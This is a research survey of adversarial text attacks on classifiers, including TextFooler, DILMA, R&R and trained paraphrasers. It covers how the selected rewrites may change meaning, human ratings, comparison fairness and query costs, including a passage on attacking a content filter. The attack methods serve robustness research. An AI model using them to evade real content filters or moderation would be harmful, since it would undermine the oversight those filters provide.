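No rule selects "the movie is funnier than the novel", although it keeps the meaning and reads naturally. It ranks second under three rules and ties for second under the fourth. The example uses scores invented to give each rule a different winner, so it can't show how often the rules disagree in practice.

Sultana and colleagues found a high BERTScore for two sentences with opposite meanings. An attack that selects the candidate with the highest BERTScore could therefore choose one that substitutes an antonym over a faithful rewrite that changes more words.

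### Why the best score may belong to a bad text

A selection rule ranks candidates by measured quality, which equals true quality plus an error. The candidate with the highest measured quality is likely to have a favourable error as well as good true quality. If all the candidates are equally good, the error alone determines which one is selected. If the errors are also normally distributed, the selected candidate's error averages 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates and 2.2 with 50.

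Selection still helps when quality is measured with error, as long as the candidates differ in true quality. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, on average half of the selected candidate's measured lead over the mean comes from true quality. Adding candidates therefore improves the selected text on average, but by less than its measured quality increases.

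Rare but large errors are more harmful. Suppose each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being a faithful rewrite that flips the label with three edits, and a 1 per cent chance of being a negation that flips it with one. A rule that picks the smallest change returns a negation whenever the candidates include one.

| Candidates | Label flips | Faithful rewrite returned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 39% |
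| 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 37% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 100 raises the apparent success rate by 10 percentage points but halves the share of inputs that get a faithful rewrite. With 100 candidates, at least one is almost always faithful, but the rule usually selects one that isn't.

An attacker can reduce the problem by filtering on meaning before selecting the smallest change. If an entailment check caught nine out of ten negations and accepted all the faithful rewrites, the share of faithful results with 100 candidates would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. With 1,000 candidates it would fall back to 37 per cent, because ten times as many negations would pass the check. A search over more candidates therefore needs a better filter. Restoring words after the label flips, as R&R does, has the same weakness if the only test is whether the label stays flipped.

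Bay and Yearick describe a similar gap in repeated problem-solving. The chance that at least one answer is right keeps rising with the number of attempts, but a majority vote picks the most common answer, which may be wrong. In that case, more attempts make the vote more certain to pick the wrong answer. They point out that automatic checkers often don't solve this, because they can also accept wrong answers, as a limited set of software tests can. A text attack can verify with certainty that the model's prediction flipped, but it has only similarly imperfect checks for whether the meaning stayed the same.

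### What a success or a failure proves

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat a successful paraphrase as direct proof that the classifier is vulnerable, while a failure shows only that none of the paraphrases tested worked. They count a text as a paraphrase if its embedding is close enough to the original's, so the proof depends on how well embedding similarity measures meaning.

The same reasoning applies to the smallest change. A real adversarial example with two word edits proves that the smallest possible change is at most two edits, but one edit might also work. To rule that out for the seven-word review above, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, an attacker would have to show that about 210,000 replacements, 240,000 insertions and seven deletions all fail. A false success gives no bound. For example, "The film is no funnier than the book" doesn't show that one edit is enough, because the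 new label may be correct.

Failures can put an upper limit on an attack's estimated success rate. If an attack fails on all of 100 independently chosen inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed on at most about 3 per cent of inputs of the same kind. A different attack, or the same one with more candidates, might succeed much more often.

We could draw a conclusion about the classifier from a failed search only if every permitted paraphrase had a tested candidate nearby. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove an approximate guarantee under this condition, using a simplified model in which paraphrases vary continuously around the original. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a paraphrase can vary. With ten directions and a spacing of a tenth of the permitted distance, it would be on the order of ten billion.

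In the FinBERT test, no paraphrase had a cosine similarity to its original above about 0.97, so the search did not test the smallest changes in meaning. Along the direction that most affects the classifier's decision, the largest gap between usable candidates typically covered 83 per cent of the permitted range.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's simplified model estimates that about 97 per cent of sentences are vulnerable, whereas the search found a success for 39 per cent. The true share is uncertain because the model underestimates how far a paraphrase must move to flip the label. The 39 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with a correlation they calculate over 184 sentences that they describe as having flipped, nearly all of the 185. Most of those flips may lie outside the distances used for the 39 per cent figure. If so, whether a sentence counts as a failure depends heavily on how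 large a change the search permits.

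## Whether the selected text keeps its original meaning

No automatic filter can guarantee that the original label is still correct for a rewrite, so several research groups have asked people to check. Some asked whether the rewrite means the same as the original, and others asked which label fits it. *R&R* treats these as separate requirements, and crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk judged each one, along with fluency.

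A rewrite can change a text's meaning without changing its correct topic. In one of RewritingSampler's published examples, a fine for Czech phone companies grows from $1.7 million to $3.2 billion. The new report is false, but a topic classifier should still give it the same label. In another, the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive becomes a "software maker". The story is still about job cuts and factory closures, but the classifier changes its label from business to technology, which is defensible for news about a software company. Xu and colleagues report no human ratings, so these examples are the only direct evidence of how well their rewrites keep the meaning.

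The table collects human evaluations of the attacks described so far. It also includes GeneticAttack, which substitutes words using a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | Question | Texts and raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler and GeneticAttack (Morris and colleagues) | Do the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5? | Film and business reviews | Averages of 3.28 and 2.70 |
| DILMA and four others (Fursov and colleagues) | Which class does the text belong to? | 200 SST-2 sentences, five crowd workers each | About 70% correct for every attack |
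| Trained paraphraser and strongest word-level search (Roth and colleagues) | Is the sentiment the same as the original's? | Rewrites of 41 financial sentences, three raters | 59% and 50% the same |
| SCPN (Iyyer and colleagues) | Does the original label still apply? | 100 successful paraphrases | 77.1% yes |
| Reviews written from scratch (Ren and colleagues) | Does the intended class apply? | 100 texts from each of two collections | 75% and 73% yes |
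| GAN attack (Zhao and colleagues) | Is the text similar to the original? | 20 sentence pairs, four responses each | 81% and 58% for two classifiers |
| BeamAttack (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Does the text preserve the meaning? | Fact-checking examples | 7% yes |

These figures cannot be used to rank the attacks. Roth and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure whether the original label still applies, and the result depends on the instructions, the dataset and how lenient the raters are.

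### "Similar" is an easier test than "the same meaning"

Morris and colleagues criticise earlier studies for asking people how "similar" two texts are. Two sentences that differ in only a few words may look similar even if they mean different things. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70, on the side of disagreement.

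A grammar checker found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of GeneticAttack's. Some of these are errors that people rarely make. The checker flagged "a" or "an" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the rewrites, as when "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". Judges who saw a mixture of real film reviews and TextFooler's rewrites told them apart with 69.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

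TextFooler does better in *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which reports automatic scores for six attacks and human ratings for three of them, TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC. The raters judged whether each text paraphrased the original, read naturally and kept the sentiment. TextFooler was generally the best of the three, and in one setting its texts seemed slightly more fluent than the originals.

The two studies' findings on meaning could both be right, since the best of three attacks can still fall short of a fixed standard. Their findings on language are harder to reconcile. The grammar checker in one study counts small errors that a reader may overlook, but the judges in the other study often noticed something wrong too.

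In *Elephant in the Room*, people rated HotFlip's rewrites of a set of Yelp reviews as poor paraphrases, but BLEU, which counts word sequences shared by two texts, gave them a high score. An automatic score for meaning agreed better with the raters. This is relevant to the smallest-change rule because word edit distance, like BLEU, gives better scores to rewrites that keep more of the original words, regardless of how the new words affect the meaning.

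### Stricter constraints and fewer successes

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but adds the grammar checker and the stricter similarity thresholds described in the first section. The table shows how this changed the ratings for meaning and the success rate against BERT.

| Texts | Rating: TextFooler, TFAdjusted | Success rate: TextFooler, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
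| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

The ratings rose to about 4, though the Yelp rating was still just below the proposed standard. The success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. On the two inference datasets, where nobody rated the texts, the rates fell from about 95 per cent to 7.2 and 14.8 per cent.

A strict threshold also rejects some good rewrites, so the fall in successes probably overstates how many of TextFooler's successes had changed the meaning. TFAdjusted's ratings come only from the few texts it could still flip, which may be the ones that needed the least change.

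Most of the fall in success rate comes from the minimum similarity required for swapped words. Removing that constraint raised TFAdjusted's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent. Removing the sentence similarity threshold instead raised it to 28.7 per cent, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 11.6 per cent. Using GeneticAttack's better search with the same strict constraints raised it to only 12.0 per cent and took an average of 4,432 queries instead of 27.

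Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym substitution if the attack has to preserve meaning and grammar, but they leave open whether this holds for paraphrases. The results in *R&R* suggest that it may not. *R&R* counts an example only if its sentence similarity to the original is above 0.95. Under this rule, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 26.0 per cent of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and R&R succeeded on 63.4 per cent. On news topic classification, the figures were 16.8 and 54.1 per cent.

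Like RewritingSampler, R&R works towards the constraint while it searches, which helps explain the difference. However, it sets no minimum similarity for individual words, the constraint that reduced TFAdjusted's success rate the most. A similarity of 0.95 is also weaker evidence than a human judgement that the text keeps its meaning.

The quality of the examples also matters to developers who train models on them. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Wrong labels could explain the difference, since a positive review that becomes negative when rewritten keeps its positive label. But TextFooler also added about nine times as many examples, which may also have contributed. Neither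 set made BERT noticeably harder to attack.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues more generally that success rates are a fundamentally flawed measure of an attack because they hide how well the similarity constraint works. It combines TextFooler and TFAdjusted with three similarity measures and compares the results using human ratings.

### What 70 per cent label accuracy means for DILMA

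Fursov and colleagues tested only whether the altered texts kept their label. They altered 200 SST-2 sentences with five attacks, had five crowd workers classify each result, and took the majority label. This matched the original label for about 70 per cent of the texts, with little difference between attacks (72 per cent for HotFlip and 70 per cent for DILMA).

With 200 sentences, the margin of error is about six percentage points in either direction, so this is a tie. The paper's abstract says that DILMA outperforms its competitors on computed metrics and in human evaluation, but these ratings do not support the claim about human evaluation.

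It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the attacks, because Fursov and colleagues don't report how well the workers labelled the unaltered sentences included to check their performance. HotFlip's result suggests that the task was hard even without much interference. RoBERTa still labelled 92 per cent of HotFlip's SST-2 texts correctly, while the workers labelled only 72 per cent of their sample correctly. DILMA did little damage if the workers would have scored, say, 75 per cent on the originals, but a lot if they would have scored 95 per cent.

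The sample does not seem to be limited to texts that fooled the victim, so the 70 per cent is not the share of DILMA's successes that are genuine either. RoBERTa mislabelled 47 per cent of the SST-2 texts from the full version of DILMA. If the 200 sentences are typical and the workers' labels are right, between 36 and 100 per cent of these successes are genuine. The share is 36 per cent if all the texts that lost their label fooled RoBERTa, which would make 30 of every 47 successes false, and 100 per cent if none of them did. A study would have to rate the successful texts separately to narrow this range.

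### Rewrites that deserve their new label

DILMA rewrites "flat, misguided comedy" as "witty and misguide good comedy", which is probably a false success. "Witty" reverses the first criticism and "good" adds praise, so if the victim model now labels the text positive, most readers would probably agree.

DILMA is likely to produce such results because neither its loss nor its selection rule measures meaning. A reasonably good sentiment classifier relies on words such as "flat" and "witty", so replacing them is often the quickest way to change its output. In all three SST-2 rewrites that Fursov and colleagues print, the main words of praise disappear. "Magnificent" becomes "united", "a solid performance" becomes "a 1964 performance", and "a gripping movie" becomes "a horror movie".

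For the same comedy review, PWWS produced "unconditional, misadvise comedy", presumably because "flat" can mean "unconditional" in phrases such as "a flat refusal". The result makes almost no sense, but it does not praise the film, so a reader who had to choose a label might still choose "negative". DILMA's version is easier to understand, but it more clearly changes the review's meaning.

Word substitution can also reverse a review's meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers would also judge the new text negative. "Motorbike" is the strangest of the three replacements, but "baffling" and "sappy" change the correct label. A check only for odd word choices could catch "motorbike" and miss the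 other two.

RewritingSampler can reverse an opinion by moving a word. One negative review says that what a film tries to sell "just won't fly with most intelligent viewers". The rewrite begins "this rather intelligent movie", so "intelligent" now describes the film instead of its audience, and the classifier's label changes to positive. RewritingSampler's similarity measure ignores word order, so it does not penalise the move itself. In another review, a promising mystery "becomes simply a monster chase film". Replacing "simply" with "quite" turns the disappointment into something like admiration.

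### The trained paraphraser and the strongest word-level attack

Roth and colleagues tested label preservation more directly by rating only successful adversarial examples. Three raters read sentences from Financial PhraseBank as an investor would and judged whether each rewrite had the same sentiment as the original. The majority vote decided. The raters were co-authors of the paper but did not know which method had produced each text.

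The trained paraphraser kept the original sentiment in 59 per cent of cases, and the strongest word-level search kept it in 50 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance. The word-level search returns at most one text per original, so its figure is based on about 41 texts and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The untrained paraphraser kept the sentiment every time, but it was tested only on easier sentences. Roth and colleagues chose 18 sentences for which all three methods had found an adversarial example and 23 for which only the other two had. The untrained paraphraser was therefore scored on only the first 18, and the other two methods on all 41.

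Multiplying each score by the method's success rate roughly estimates how often an attacker would get a genuine example. The raters saw texts from the trained paraphraser with low-diversity beam search, which succeeded on about 80 per cent of the financial sentences. If 59 per cent of those successes are genuine and the attacker picks one at random, the attack produces a genuine example for about 47 per cent of inputs. The word-level search does so for 46 per cent (half of 91), and the untrained paraphraser for at most 21 per cent, because that is its highest success rate with any decoding method. Training therefore seems worthwhile even after the invalid examples are removed, but it gives no clear advantage over the best word-level attack.

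Roth and colleagues could also have used these ratings to test the smallest-change rule. The trained paraphraser often produced dozens of successful candidates for one sentence, so they grouped the candidates by similarity and drew a varied sample of roughly 6 to 12 for the raters. Comparing the candidates for each sentence would show whether those with the fewest edits kept their sentiment more often, but the published figure combines them all.

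### Large language models as writers and judges

Przybyła and colleagues developed TREPAT partly because human evaluation of BeamAttack and its competitors had shown that word substitution often damages meaning. Their own annotators rated both naturalness and meaning, and found TREPAT better at preserving meaning.

A rephrasing used to illustrate TREPAT shows why a language model can do better. The original article compares a politician's health care plan to "lying Americans into wars". The model rewrites this as a plan based on "deceitful strategies that trick Americans into wars". This changes many words and makes the comparison slightly more specific, but the accusation is just as hostile. A reader who considered the first version partisan would probably consider the second partisan too.

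Such models tend to soften crude language, which is a bigger problem for this task than it would be for topic classification. A label such as "propaganda" or "offensive" can depend on tone as well as content, so a rewrite that makes the same claim in neutral words may keep the original meaning in most raters' view but need a different label.

The same problem arises when a language model is the judge. DyDec's similarity checker, for example, accepted the tweet with its sexist insult removed. Asking the checker which label the new text should have would be closer to the real question, but the checker would then be another text classifier, which the rewrite might also fool.

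Llama was a more lenient judge than GPT-4o, so a threshold of 6 or 7 out of 10 is less strict with Llama. Researchers could set a threshold for each model by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same rewrites, as Morris and colleagues did for embedding similarity. The comparison would need to include rewrites in which a single word changes the label, because a judge that recognises only obvious contradictions can still agree with people on most other pairs.

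## Whether comparisons with greedy word substitution are fair

Studies of generated rewrites usually compare them with TextFooler, PWWS or BERT-Attack, but few run both attacks under the same conditions. The table lists the conditions for seven comparisons, with the generative attack first in each row. "First flip" means the attack stops as soon as the label changes.

| Comparison | Victim access | Constraints | Text length | Queries per text | Outputs and selection |
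|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILMA, PWWS | substitute only; scores | each attack's own | averages of 7 to 18 words | no common limit | one each; fewest edits, first flip |
| GBDA optimised on GPT-2, TextFooler | GPT-2's gradients and victim's labels; scores | each attack's own | news items to full film reviews | up to 1,000; no limit | one each; first flip for both |
| RewritingSampler, TextFooler | labels; scores | same filter afterwards | single sentences to full reviews | no common limit | about 100; one |
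| Trained paraphraser, TextFooler | scores for both | same five, plus two for TextFooler | up to 32 tokens | 48; average of 52 | any of 48; one |
| XVD, BERT-Attack | gradients and scores; scores | same checks afterwards | up to 32 tokens | 32; no matched limit | one each; best quality, first flip |
| Multilingual XVD, CLARE and BAE-R | gradients and scores; scores | same checks afterwards | up to 32 tokens | 32; limits from 16 to 4,096 | one each; best quality, first flip |
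| TREPAT, BERT-Attack | scores for both | each attack's own | averages of 24 to 709 words | 50 for both | one each; first flip for both |

### Which side the conditions favour

XVD trains with the victim's gradients, while its word-level baselines use only the victim's scores, so XVD has an advantage. DILMA is at a disadvantage because it has to choose a text without testing it on the victim. Fursov and colleagues don't make clear whether PWWS searched on the victim or on the substitute. If it used the substitute, that could explain why PWWS did so much worse in their study than in others. DILMA also selects for few edits, and texts with fewer edits score higher on their main metric.

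All three comparisons by Roth and colleagues exclude texts of more than 32 tokens. In the multilingual study, they explain that longer texts are hard to paraphrase, so the limit removes inputs on which their attacks would probably do worst. In the reinforcement-learning study, they also tried texts of up to 48 tokens and found no noticeable difference, but 48 tokens is less than a third of the length of a typical IMDB review.

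Short texts can also make word substitution look worse. The multilingual baselines did worse on German, and Roth and colleagues suggest this is partly because the German test texts were shorter and replacing a token affects the fluency of a short text more. But word-level attacks need less computation on short texts, since there are fewer words to rank and replace.

In the reinforcement-learning study, the word-level attacks could not change very common words or change the same word twice, but the paraphraser could do both. Even identical constraints can favour one method. For the multilingual comparison, Roth and colleagues set the minimum similarity at 0.6 after seeing that their paraphraser scored around 0.65 before adversarial training. The word-level rewrites they print score between 0.92 and 0.99, so this threshold hardly restricts them. XVD's rewrites score between 0.71 and 0.82 and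 would all fail at 0.85, the threshold in the English study, although the two studies compute similarity with different models.

A higher similarity threshold would not necessarily make the comparison fairer, because it could keep a rewrite that reverses the opinion and reject one that only drops the praise. For the review "I love that it keeps the wine cold", CLARE's rewrite begins "I not love" and has a similarity score of 0.96, while XVD's "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!" scores 0.82.

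The number of outputs favours the paraphrasers too. In the reinforcement-learning study, any of 48 paraphrases could count as the success, while each word-level attack returned at most one text. To correct for this, the multilingual study takes only one text from XVD, but that text is still the best of up to 32 candidates, whereas the baselines stop at their first flip. A word-level attack that kept searching and then chose its best text would probably pass the quality checks more often.

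Roth and colleagues also used test set results to choose the training temperature and decoding method for their comparison. This probably inflated the paraphraser's score only a little, since beam search had the highest success rate at both temperatures on both datasets.

### How many inputs it takes to repay the training

Suppose training takes Q queries, the trained attack takes n queries per input and word substitution takes q. For N inputs, the totals are Q + nN and qN, so training pays off after

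Q / (q − n) inputs.

We can estimate Q for Rotten Tomatoes from the appendix to the reinforcement-learning study. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, the model generates one paraphrase for each of 2,972 reviews. It then generates 48 more for each of them, to update the reward baselines, and 48 for each of 367 validation reviews. The total is 2,972 + 48 × (2,972 + 367) = 163,244 queries per epoch. Training lasts at most 100 epochs, so the 100-epoch figures in the table are upper limits for one run.

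With n = 48, the paraphraser uses 4 fewer queries per input than TextFooler (q = 52) and 928 fewer than the strongest word-level search (q = 976).

| Training | Queries (Q) | Inputs needed, compared with TextFooler | Inputs needed, compared with the strongest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 163,000 | 41,000 | 176 |
| 100 epochs | 16.3 million | 4.1 million | 17,600 |
| Three runs of 100 epochs | 49.0 million | 12.2 million | 52,800 |

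The last row is relevant because Roth and colleagues trained three models for each condition and kept the best. On their 359 test reviews, the paraphraser used about 333,000 fewer queries than the strongest search, roughly the number needed for two epochs of training, and 1,436 fewer than TextFooler. Training on Financial PhraseBank could take about 15 million queries, and the paraphraser would have to attack 11,700 inputs to save that many compared with the strongest search.

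The formula assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. The paraphraser succeeded more often than TextFooler, so it compares better when queries are counted per success. If the averages include failed attacks, the paraphraser needed 56 queries per success and TextFooler needed 77. The queries saved would then equal those used in the 100 training epochs after about 790,000 successes, instead of after 4.1 million inputs. The paraphraser uses fewer queries than the strongest search but succeeds less often.

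These numbers rule out training directly against a content filter that accepts, say, 100 posts a day, because one epoch would take four and a half years. An attacker with a private copy of the filter could train without a query limit, but could also run a 976-query word search on it. The paraphraser's remaining advantages would be speed and the kinds of rewrite it can produce.

Training XVD also takes queries, which its count of 32 leaves out. In the multilingual study, Roth and colleagues regularly test 16 candidates for each of 1,000 validation reviews during training, and they stop only after 12 checks without improvement. The victim has to classify about 200,000 texts for those 12 checks alone.

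Equal query counts don't mean equal running times either. A query takes about ten times as long in multilingual CLARE as in multilingual BAE-R, because the time includes preparing the text.

### Different searches over the same synonyms

A generative attack differs from TextFooler both in the texts it can produce and in how it searches among them. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separated these two factors for word substitution by running the same search methods in three search spaces, each with its own constraints and source of synonyms.

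Earlier papers often changed the search and the constraints together. The TextFooler paper, for example, compares its attack with a genetic attack that used a different check on the altered text. Yoo and colleagues consider another case more serious. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* claimed that its Metropolis–Hastings attack beat the genetic attack, but its attack did not have to preserve the meaning. Yoo and colleagues could not replicate the results.

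The table shows their results for a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of queries per successful attack and the perturbation rate. Particle swarm optimisation maintains a population of altered texts and repeatedly mixes them with the best versions found so far.

| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked once by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7%, 189, 6.9% | 91.9%, 364, 5.1% | 54.3%, 238, 9.4% |
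| Greedy, with all words reconsidered at each step | 39.5%, 810, 3.4% | 93.2%, 3,668, 2.5% | 63.2%, 1,480, 4.8% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546, 3.2% | 95.6%, 19,810, 2.4% | 67.3%, 9,674, 4.5% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279, 6.6% | 96.6%, 62,346, 6.1% | 74.9%, 28,971, 9.7% |

The search space had a much larger effect on success than the search method. With TextFooler's ranking, success rose from 33.7 to 91.9 per cent when the replacements came from HowNet instead of embeddings, partly because the embedding space also required a similarity of 0.9 between the swapped words. Changing the search method within one space added at most 21 percentage points. A generative attack may therefore succeed more often than TextFooler because its limits on acceptable text are looser.

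The search method mattered more for the size of the change. Beam search changed about half as many words as ranking by deletion, using the same synonyms and constraints. This comparison is fairer than most because the perturbation rates cover only reviews that every method could flip, so a method doesn't look worse for succeeding on harder texts. The difference was smaller on Rotten Tomatoes, where beam search reduced the perturbation rate from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent with embedding neighbours as substitutes.

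A generated rewrite with fewer edits than TextFooler's is therefore weak evidence that generation helps find small changes. Beam search over synonyms is a better baseline, and Yoo and colleagues recommend it for inputs of a sentence or two, where the number of extra queries is manageable. The reinforcement-learning study includes such a search, while the XVD study's only greedy baselines are TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

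Yoo and colleagues also ranked words by the size of the victim's gradient. This saves queries, but methods that rank words by deleting or hiding them did at least as well in 12 of 15 tests. XVD still has an advantage from its access to gradients, because it uses them to learn what to write and not just to find important words.

The best method also depends on the query limit. On the two review datasets, attacks that rank the words once have relatively high success rates after few queries, but greedy search with reconsideration and beam search overtake them with more queries. At the smallest limits, even a random order beats ranking by deletion, which must use its first queries to rank the words. BERT-Attack showed the same pattern on long news articles in the TREPAT comparison. Success rates at several limits, as in the multilingual XVD study, are therefore more informative than a result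 at a single limit.

### Whether defences against word swaps stop generated rewrites

Adversarial training means retraining a classifier with adversarial examples. Most of the retraining tests described so far, including DILMA's, measure whether a classifier resists more examples from the same attack, so they don't show whether training on word substitutions also protects against whole-sentence rewrites.

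*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether protection against one attack carries over to others, using models that score texts instead of assigning them to classes. One type, the reranker, scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. Some attacks change words in an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises.

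The table shows results for rerankers that were trained differently. For the word swaps, each cell gives the success rate and the average number of edits, with a failed attack counted as 512 edits. The first attack uses gradients to choose its swaps, and the second uses a masked language model.

| Adversarial training | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
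| None | 97.9%, 62 | 93.8%, 88 | 21.1% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 88.3%, 178 | 91.4%, 111 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 100%, 52 | 95.9%, 83 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 98.3%, 55 | 94.5%, 88 | 21.1% |
| Several methods combined | 94.5%, 151 | 92.4%, 116 | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on gradient-guided swaps nearly tripled the number of edits that the same attack needed. It helped a little against the other swaps but not against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated the insertion attack but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps. But for reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, training on inserted text also made them harder to fool with word swaps.

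These results give little reason to expect that training on synonym swaps would stop a paraphraser that adds, deletes and reorders words. But the evidence is indirect, because Tamber and colleagues tested neither a paraphrase attack nor a text classifier. A defence could work differently against an inserted sentence than against a good paraphrase, because only the inserted sentence adds unrelated content.

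Training the reranker to score each paraphrase like its original gave little protection against word swaps. The paraphrases came from a general language model and were not selected to fool the reranker, whereas the swaps used in training were chosen to raise its score. Adversarial paraphrases might therefore protect better. Tamber and colleagues cite MixAT (2025), which combines such paraphrases with small changes to the word vectors when training chatbots. They report that the two methods complement each other but often make the chatbot less useful.

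To defend a classifier, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* trains a second copy of it on both the original texts and the generator's adversarial examples. The method assumes that every generated text keeps the original label, so the defence depends on the same checks of meaning as the attack.

A robustness test also needs a strong enough attack. Tamber and colleagues let their word-swap attacks score 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 texts, because smaller budgets made the models look more robust than they were. A defended classifier that withstands 50 queries could still fail against a longer search.

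### A comparison that separates generation from selection

A fair test would pair each candidate generator with each selection rule. One generator would be a paraphraser and the other a beam search over synonyms. Both would submit the same number of different texts per input, for example 50, to the same victim model. The beam search would continue after its first success until it had submitted all 50. One selection rule would return the first successful text, and the other would return the successful text with the smallest word edit distance from the input.

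Suppose human raters found that the attacks produced genuine adversarial examples for the following shares of inputs (all invented).

| | First success | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 30% | 38% |
| Paraphraser | 36% | 50% |

Comparing word substitution that stops at its first success with a paraphraser that selects the smallest change would show a difference of 20 percentage points. Changing only the generation method accounts for 6 of these points, and changing only the selection rule accounts for 8. The other 6 arise because selecting the smallest change helps more with the paraphraser's candidates than with those from word substitution. Readers cannot separate these effects if a study reports only the two methods' results, 30% and 50%.

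Beam search uses the victim model's scores to choose what to try next, while a paraphraser can write all its candidates in advance. A third generator that picks replacements at random from the same synonyms would show how much this feedback contributes. The same checks on meaning and language should apply to all three, with no extra rules about which words may change. Using an untrained paraphraser would avoid having to account for training. With a trained one, experimenters would have to add its training queries to the total and average over several training runs instead of choosing the best.

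The experimenters should test single sentences and texts of several hundred words, and report results at several query limits. They should compare the size of the changes only on inputs where every generator succeeded, as Yoo and colleagues did. Raters who don't know which attack produced a text should decide whether the original label still applies.
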